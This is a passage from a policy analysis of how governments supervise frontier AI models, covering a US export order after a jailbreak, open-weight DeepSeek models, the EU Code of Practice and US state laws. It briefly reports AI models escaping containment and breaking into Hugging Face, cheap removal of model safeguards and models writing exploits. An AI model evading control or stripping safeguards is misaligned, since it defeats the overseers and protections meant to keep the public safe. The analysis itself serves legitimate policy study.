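If the Commission had learned of the same jailbreak in September and considered it as dangerous as the American officials did, it could have tried to keep Fable 5 off the EU market with an emergency measure, perhaps almost as quickly as Lutnick acted. But such a measure would have taken the model away from a bank's security staff in Madrid, while a criminal in Brazil who wanted to attack the bank would still have had access to it.

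The American order avoided that problem, though partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans and cut off everyone else. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June had roughly that result, since the approved organisations were American. A home state's power to withdraw a dangerous model worldwide also lets it keep a useful one for itself.

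In May, before the order, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. After the shutdown, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected that ENISA had waited for a private company's permission and that the US could block access overnight.

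### Does the American power amount to global oversight?

US power can arguably substitute for a global regulator, at least for American models. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials claimed, Washington's order protected power stations in Kenya as well as Ohio, without Kenya needing an AI law or inspectors. Most of the companies with the most capable models are American, so the US government could cover much of the frontier on its own. It also acted within hours, which no international body could have done.

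However, the order protected Kenya only as a side effect. The test under export law is whether a technology could strengthen America's adversaries, and a model that gave dangerous medical advice in Hindi might not meet it. The countries that lost access had no right to see the evidence or to appeal. Some of them had been using the models for defence, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

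Export controls are also a poor tool for supervision inside the United States. They apply only when technology crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, so they do not obviously cover a company whose American staff test a dangerous model at a US office. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would give the government the power to shut down AI models, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

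Export law also gives the government no general right to learn about models before their release. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to share them voluntarily up to 30 days in advance. Kessler told Congress that companies which ignored this request now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat may work well on a company with customers abroad, but it is weaker for one that has no plans to export.

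The power also covers only technology subject to American law. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could write the same exploit that had helped to get Fable 5 suspended. Lutnick could order Anthropic to deny access to every foreigner, but a similar letter to Kimi's developer in China would not have had comparable force, and Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout June.

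## Open-weight models that can be copied anywhere

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on servers under its control. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, could not do the same with R1, which it released in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt such a model outside the developer's app. R1's MIT licence also lets people rename the model and sell products built on it.

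### Why a developer cannot recall a downloaded model

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. A company with a one-gigabit internet connection can download it in about an hour and a half and can then run it without DeepSeek. The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as having it returned, taken out of service or disabled. DeepSeek can do none of these things to a file on someone else's computer. It could delete its own copy or publish a safer version, but nobody with a copy of R1 would have to switch.

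A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the usual ways of dealing with misuse. It cannot see what people ask the model, close an abuser's account or add a filter later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps only until someone retrains it. In a joint report in November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing power.

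The company Zhipu developed that model. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario had been that an open equivalent of Mythos would appear within 18 months. By the American developer's assessment, one appeared within about three months.

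Open weights make a model easier to test. ENISA spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to CEPS, whereas the AI Office can download R1 and test it without asking DeepSeek. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by October 2025. The weights do not reveal which risks DeepSeek knew about or what data it used, so the Office still needs the company to answer those questions.

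### Which duties open models escape

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and cooperate with the Commission. To qualify, it must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, change and distribute it, and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but not the training data.

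The European Commission adds that the provider may not charge for these freedoms. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the licences of some newer Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a licence is probably not "free and open-source" in the Commission's sense.

Providers of open-source models also do not need an authorised representative in the EU. The exemption is awkward because the AI Office most needs a local contact when a developer has no office in Europe.

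All three exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk. The provider then has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic, and needs a representative if it is based outside the EU. Under Article 54, the representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. The Office therefore loses its contact with a defiant developer just as it learns of the problem.

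R1 probably fell below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the parameters in use by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and by six. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13, or about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 threshold. To reach the threshold, R1's additional training would have had to use about twice as much computation as V3's training did.

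Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that R1's success led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. The Commission could also designate a model like R1 individually. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that European officials feared a race to the bottom in which developers skimp on safeguards to release similar models quickly. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet R1's few remaining duties because it released the model before August 2025.

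### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that adapts a model becomes a provider if the adaptation uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. For R1, that threshold would be about 1.1×10^24 operations. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and any new training data.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards comes nowhere near that threshold. Suppose a person spends $3,000 renting advanced chips at $2 an hour, which buys 1,500 hours. At a realistic 4×10^14 operations a second, the chips perform about 2×10^21 operations, roughly 500 times too few to make that person a provider of a modified R1. The rule sensibly exempts a hospital that teaches a model its medical vocabulary, but it depends on how much computation went into a change, regardless of how dangerous the result is.

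A company can also become the provider without changing the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* says that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU normally remains the provider when another company builds it into a product sold in Europe. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, the other company becomes the provider instead. A Chinese developer could therefore pass on its duties with a sentence in its licence. The AI Office might gain a provider it can reach more easily, but that company would struggle to summarise training data it has never seen.

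### Italy's action against the DeepSeek app

The AI Act's duties for model providers did not yet apply when DeepSeek released R1, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR.

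The Garante found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and that existing users could keep using the service. On 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It objected, among other things, that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. The ban was still in force a year later.

The order concerned DeepSeek's handling of personal data and did not cover the model. The weights stayed on Hugging Face, where an Italian company could still download them. One of the Garante's main concerns was that data was sent to China, but a firm in Milan that runs R1 on its own computers sends none there. The continued availability of the weights is therefore not a fair test of the order, although CEPS cites it to show how hard it is to enforce European law against a foreign developer.

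Christakis and Raj report that South Korea won much greater concessions from DeepSeek. The company admitted that it had neglected Korean law and withdrew its app from the stores on 15 February 2025. The app returned ten weeks later with a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which includes an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also acknowledge that DeepSeek, with fewer than 200 employees, may simply have been overwhelmed by a dozen investigations at once.

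Even a cooperative developer can do little about downloaded copies of its model. In September and October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If they were running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut them off, even if the Korean authorities had asked it to.

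### Have Chinese developers answered the AI Office?

It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer received one of the AI Office's requests in August 2026. It is plausible that one did, because a spokesman said the Commission had contacted companies in Asia. But Virkkunen did not name the recipients to Euractiv, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have been publicly named in connection with the Office's later questions. Without a list of recipients, outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese company failed to reply.

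MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse.

No Chinese developer signed the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025, and it is unclear whether any has since. Nor did they sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed that code by early August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), and the only Chinese signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo. Both codes are voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the law.

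In May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative under the GDPR, and within a week DeepSeek had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an establishment in the EU, so the Commission would probably find little property to seize if it ever fined DeepSeek. Prighter's founder, Mätzler, writes that the AI Office now expects model providers to have appointed a representative under the AI Act too. A GDPR mandate does not meet that requirement.

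### Duties for Hugging Face and GitHub

In its June 2026 commentary, CEPS proposed that the EU impose duties on the platforms that distribute these models. It called Hugging Face and GitHub, a software-sharing site, "the chokepoint the file actually passes through". Both are easier for EU regulators to reach than DeepSeek, since Hugging Face has an office in Paris and GitHub belongs to Microsoft.

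CEPS does not specify the duties. The EU could require platforms to remove a model when the Commission orders it. Before platforms host a very capable model, it could also require them to check that the developer has appointed a representative and assessed the risks.

An attempt to use app stores in this way failed in 2025. Berlin's data protection authority had asked DeepSeek to stop sending data to China or withdraw its app from the German stores. When DeepSeek did neither, the authority notified Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app. Christakis and Raj add that such notices leave private companies to judge complicated legal disputes. Requiring app stores to carry out a Commission decision would avoid both problems.

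But it would not stop people from copying the files. CEPS acknowledges that they spread through mirrors (duplicates on other sites) and torrents, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. A developer could also publish its model on a Chinese platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Platforms would also struggle to recognise the models they are supposed to remove. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. A platform can compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of a banned model, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint.

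Removal would still affect ordinary businesses, which tend to get their models from well-known sites and would be wary of a torrent of uncertain origin. Criminals have less reason to care where a model comes from. A removal duty would therefore be a poor way to prevent attacks, because it would reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Checks before publication look more useful. CEPS wants defenders to have time to prepare before attackers get an open equivalent of a model like Mythos. Even a few weeks' delay could help defenders, provided the developer did not publish elsewhere first.

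The duty would do some harm to open research. Academics use open weights to study how models work, and safety testers can examine them without a developer's permission. A platform at risk of a fine would probably delete doubtful uploads without investigating them, and a doctoral student is less able than Alibaba to contest a deletion. The EU could limit this harm by applying the duty only to new models with systemic risk. That seems worth trying, but a general duty to search for altered copies would burden thousands of researchers and still miss the people it was meant to stop.

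### The same difficulty in Washington

The US government has not found a way to recall these models either, despite its power over American companies. The House report of 20 November examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

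The US government therefore has no payment to block or contract to cancel. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to Zhipu but does not stop Americans from downloading its model.

The chairmen compare the situation with that of Huawei, whose equipment American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. The carriers could find that equipment, but the House Homeland Security Committee argues that a model is much harder to trace because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

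The report is a political document by two Republican chairmen who want to counter China, and three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. It is better evidence that models are hard to trace, because the committees had trouble tracing them even with document requests and briefings from the companies.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of a set of 12 recommendations. The US government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, introduce an "AI bill of materials", evaluate Chinese models systematically and support an American open-weight alternative. These measures would influence which models Americans use but would not withdraw copies already circulating abroad.

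### Who remains within Europe's reach

European authorities can take similar steps at home. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its software for managing products, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to a DeepSeek model. If such a company sells an AI system in the EU, it must meet the Act's rules for that system, whoever made the model. Governments can also forbid particular uses. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from its public administration, and its cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning that obliges operators of critical infrastructure to assess the risk and take countermeasures.

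These rules depend on people knowing which model they are using. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly relying on Chinese models contained in open-source software.

For the largest models, cloud companies may be a better point of control than download sites. Running the full R1 takes a server with several of the most expensive chips, which many users would have to rent. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to question a cloud company about a model it hosts, but the EU could add that power. Smaller models run on a laptop, so rules for cloud companies would not affect them.

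| Who has the model | What European authorities can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign developer | Request information, fine it, order it to stop supplying the model in the EU | Copies already downloaded, and assets outside the EU |
| A European company that uses the model | Supervise its products, ban some uses, fine it | Uses that the company has not noticed or disclosed |
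| A hosting platform with a European business | Order it to remove illegal content, and impose new duties by law | Mirrors, torrents and foreign platforms |
| A cloud company in Europe | Apply data protection and cybersecurity law, and add duties by law | Customers who rent computers elsewhere |
| A criminal abroad with a copy | Ask that country's police for help | The copy itself |

China could exert more control over its companies' future models than over those already released, because it can tell the companies not to publish the weights. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports a proposal to keep the most sensitive models in the country. European companies would then get no updates to models they depend on, though anyone who had downloaded earlier versions could keep using them.

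## The Code of Practice and the spread of EU rules through companies

European authorities can do little about a model file that people have already copied, but they have more influence over companies that want to keep selling in Europe. That influence may also benefit people elsewhere. If a company makes a model safer to satisfy the AI Office and sells the same model in Brazil, Brazilians benefit without needing their own law or inspectors. This is the best argument that a regional authority can partly substitute for a global one.

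### How one market's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this spread of European rules the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. It distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. It credits the GDPR with both.

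Companies are more likely to apply EU rules abroad under five conditions:

- The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules.
- The EU is able to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful.
- It is expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

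The cost of a separate version probably matters most for general-purpose models. A company that trained one model for Europe and another for everyone else would pay twice for training, the most expensive part of its work. But it can vary filters, features and release dates by country quite cheaply. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for changes to the model itself than for changes to the software around it.

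A provider might find that its model can help a novice make a pathogen. If it removes the relevant papers from the training data, or retrains the model to refuse dangerous questions, its customers in Nairobi get the safer model too. If it adds a filter that blocks those questions, it could switch the filter on only in Europe. Using the filter elsewhere would be voluntary, though most companies would probably do so because an unfiltered version would earn them little and could embarrass them badly.

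Siegmann and Anderljung thought that developers of general-purpose models might want every product built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. The prediction was tentative because the proposed AI Act did not yet contain rules for such models. They also credited the EU with high regulatory capacity, which looks optimistic given that the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people.

### What the Code asks of a provider

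The Code of Practice is a good test of the theory because it turns the Act's brief duties into detailed procedures that a company could use anywhere. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all model providers, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

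The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A company first writes a framework for managing its risks, which it must finalise at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. In the framework, the company defines measurable levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far.

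For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It must decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding.

The AI Office normally receives the results in a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The company may also have to update the report after a near miss, which partly makes up for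 the Act's narrow definition of a serious incident.

After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

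The chapter reaches further than the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market, because signatories promise to continue "development" or "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and a company in California mostly does both there. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lenient company could follow the procedure and still proceed with a model that a stricter one would stop.

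The security commitment also has a large exception for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense, because a thief could download the open-weight model instead. But as open-weight models improve, the Code will require companies to protect fewer of their own models.

### Who signed and what they gain

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It is not clear why the list shrank. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on it. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

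Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation.

In September 2026, both companies joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They evidently do not object to all safety promises. One difference between the commitment and the Code is that the Commission can enforce a law using information from the Code's signatories, while the White House commitment is part of a self-regulatory approach.

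A company that signs the Code should face lighter supervision, although signing does not prove that it complies with the Act. The European Commission tells companies that do not sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It says these companies may also receive more requests for information and access to their models. Meta therefore cannot ignore the Code entirely. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can also expect smaller fines.

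Signatories also have a say in how the Code works in practice. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that they belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that first met in late January 2026. But a company may withdraw its signature at any time.

Christoph argues that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories would give them a reason to sign. There had been no such scrutiny by December. The only companies publicly named as having received questions from the AI Office were OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. The Office may have questioned Meta privately, but private scrutiny does little to persuade other companies to sign.

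### Does an assessment made for Brussels protect anyone else?

For the most serious risks, the Code's benefits should extend beyond the EU. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the Code and California's law on advanced AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If OpenAI learns that a model can help build a weapon, that finding applies wherever the same model is used.

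It is harder to show how much of this work OpenAI does because of the EU. The company says that its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) adds that the company had tested its models before release for years. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a late draft of the Code with measures that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. Where the two overlap, users in Lagos would have benefited without the Code.

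The Code may still make good practice harder to abandon. A company that stopped testing for biological risks to beat a rival to market would have to explain this in its next Model Report, and the AI Office could then question the company and fine it for misleading answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may also shape what people around the world expect of AI developers. For example, a government without an AI law could ask a company why it does less for that country's citizens than it has promised Europeans.

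An assessment made for the AI Office would be less useful for harms that occur only outside Europe. For example, a model might pass every test that matters to the Office and still give dangerous medical advice in Hausa.

### Products kept out of Europe

The theory also fails if a company offers Europeans less instead of offering everyone the same product. Apple did this in June 2026 with Siri AI, its new assistant. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) prevented it from including the assistant in its next iPhone and iPad software in the EU. The DMA requires the largest platforms to give competitors access on equal terms.

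Apple said that the Commission's interpretation of the DMA would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. It had proposed introducing a solution over 18 months, but the Commission rejected the proposal. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as replying that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products, that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, and that EU law is "non-negotiable". The two sides seem to be describing the same proposal, and they disagree about whether rivals should have had to wait.

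Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with Commissioner Virkkunen on 30 June, but Siri AI stayed blocked on EU iPhones (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August the Commission published its own account, which contradicts Apple's, according to Lefebvre (2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). This was the second time Apple had delayed its AI features in Europe, and it gave no release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

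Siri AI shows how easily a company can withhold a feature in one region. Apple planned to offer the assistant to Europeans on Mac computers, whose operating system the Commission has not designated under the DMA. It could use the same model in Europe and decide for each device whether to offer the assistant. This fits the view of Siegmann and Anderljung, who doubted in 2022 that much of the DMA would change products outside Europe. It is weak evidence against the AI Act having such an effect, however, because Apple's complaint concerned competition rules, and the Act would apply to the model whether Europeans used it on a phone or a Mac.

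Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family released in April 2025, does not allow people who live in the EU, or companies with their main place of business there, to use the models directly. They may still use products that others build on the models. Meta had decided in 2024 to keep such models out of the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

The AI Office's claim to authority over a model is also weaker when the developer withholds the model for reasons unrelated to Europe, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

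These cases show that companies can split access by region even when the underlying model is the same everywhere. If strict rules cause them to do so, people outside Europe gain no protection from those rules. The cases do not show that the Act's rules for models are driving developers away, since Apple blamed another law, Meta complained about regulation in general, and Anthropic was worried about misuse.

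### Pressure from Washington

The US government has put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. According to Bertuzzi, when the first companies signed the Code in August 2025, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. Later that month, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and rules discriminated against American companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

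In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The Commission answered that its rules applied equally to all companies operating in the EU. The same month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

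Most of these threats concerned the EU's platform laws and digital taxes, and the EU did not weaken its rules for general-purpose models in the 2026 Omnibus. The pressure may have affected enforcement, but the AI Office's small staff could equally explain its caution. If companies come to believe the EU will avoid fining American firms, they will have less reason to follow its strictest rules in Europe, let alone elsewhere.

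The Code itself gives the United States another way to interfere. Signatories must give the AI Office their Model Reports unredacted, unless national security laws require redactions. The United States could use such laws to make a company remove its results on hacking or biological weapons, the parts the Office needs most. It has not publicly done so, but in June the Commerce Department treated even foreigners' use of two Anthropic models as a national security matter.

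### What other governments receive

No other government gains a right to the AI Office's files when a company signs the Code. Companies send Model Reports to the Office, and incident reports to the Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Article 78, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, allows but does not require the Commission to share confidential information with some foreign regulators. The public receives only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries.

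Of the five things a supervisor may be able to do, company practice can therefore spread some of the benefits but none of the powers:

| Ability | What can reach people outside the EU | What other governments do not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Be told | Incidents and risks that a company makes public | A right to be notified by a deadline |
| See documents | Published summaries of frameworks and Model Reports | The full reports, or answers to their own questions |
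| Test the model | Published findings, and fixes that follow from testing | Access to the model, or a say in what is tested |
| Order a change | Changes to a model that the company sells everywhere | An order that covers their own market |
| Punish refusal | More careful conduct by a company that fears an EU fine | A penalty they can impose |

The Code could still make it easier for other governments to ask for information. Once a company has written a Model Report, sending a copy to Kenya's government takes little extra work. Christoph similarly argues that regulators elsewhere could build on EU compliance information if it is useful and portable. But a company can refuse to share its test results with Kenya unless Kenya has a law that requires them and can enforce it.

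## How other jurisdictions supervise the same models

Few governments outside the EU have binding rules for general-purpose AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. China and South Korea also have binding rules, while Japan, Britain and the US federal government rely mainly on developers' cooperation. A large American developer can fall under most of these regimes with a single model.

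The table compares the regimes by the five abilities of a supervisor and lists what brings a developer under each one. "Voluntary" means the developer can refuse.

| Regime | Trigger | Be told | See documents | Test the model | Order a change | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a model on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 operations | New models in two weeks; serious incidents | On request | Yes | Yes, up to withdrawal from the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
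| California | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents in 15 days; summaries of internal risks | Published reports; general subpoena powers | No | Not under this law | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | As California, if the model has a link to the state | Incidents in 72 hours; summaries of internal risks; a disclosure statement | Published reports; more if the state adds rules | No | Not under this law | $1 million, then $3 million |
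| Illinois, from 2027 | As California | As New York | Redacted audit reports, from 2028 | No, but a private auditor checks compliance | Enforcement only through the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | No general trigger; export law for some technology | Voluntary | Voluntary | By agreement | Can restrict exports | Export-law penalties only |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Filing and security assessment | On inspection | Yes | Correct, suspend or block a service | Set by other laws, such as 5% of turnover for grave data protection breaches |
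| South Korea | Effect on Korea; safety duties from 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | During an investigation | No express power | Stop or correct a breach | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan | Developing or using AI | Voluntary | Voluntary | By agreement | Advice only | None |
| Britain | Agreement with the developer | Voluntary | Voluntary | By agreement | No | None |

### Three American states with almost the same law

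California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 is not covered because its training used only about one-thirtieth of California's threshold.

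The law addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is much broader and includes damage to fundamental rights.

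California requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These duties apply even before a model is released. A large company that runs a very large, untested model only in its California office must include it in its risk management, whereas the EU's authority over the same model is in dispute. Huxiu points out, however, that the main public disclosures are required only once a model is deployed.

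The summaries are also the company's own account, and California can't test the model to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that the law will produce the evidence for better ones. But the evidence since July supports the critics on verification. California learned of most of OpenAI's containment failures through subpoenas in its lawsuit investigation, which did not depend on SB 53.

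Another weakness of the law is that all frontier developers must report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up that has spent $2 billion of investors' money on training and earns $100 million a year must report, but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it doesn't. The EU's fixed ceiling allows fines of up to €15 million for such a company.

New York first passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, then replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, identifies the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's law.

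The other differences are mostly administrative. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and a contact person before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, which is part of the state's financial regulator. The filing requirement is a little like a licence, except that the office does not assess whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company that skipped the filing for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The office can also make rules, a more important power that it could use to demand further information after an incident.

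The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may limit its notes. The state receives a redacted report.

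The audit checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with lax standards could pass. But an auditor would notice if a company had promised to test for biological weapons and hadn't. Nobody can check this systematically in California. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

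Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers will use the same models there and everywhere else. That seems right for published frameworks, since a company is unlikely to write a weaker one for Texas, although Texas can't enforce the framework.

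California may soon require much more. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting recommendations, described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set the safety standards, require independent testing during training and before release, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

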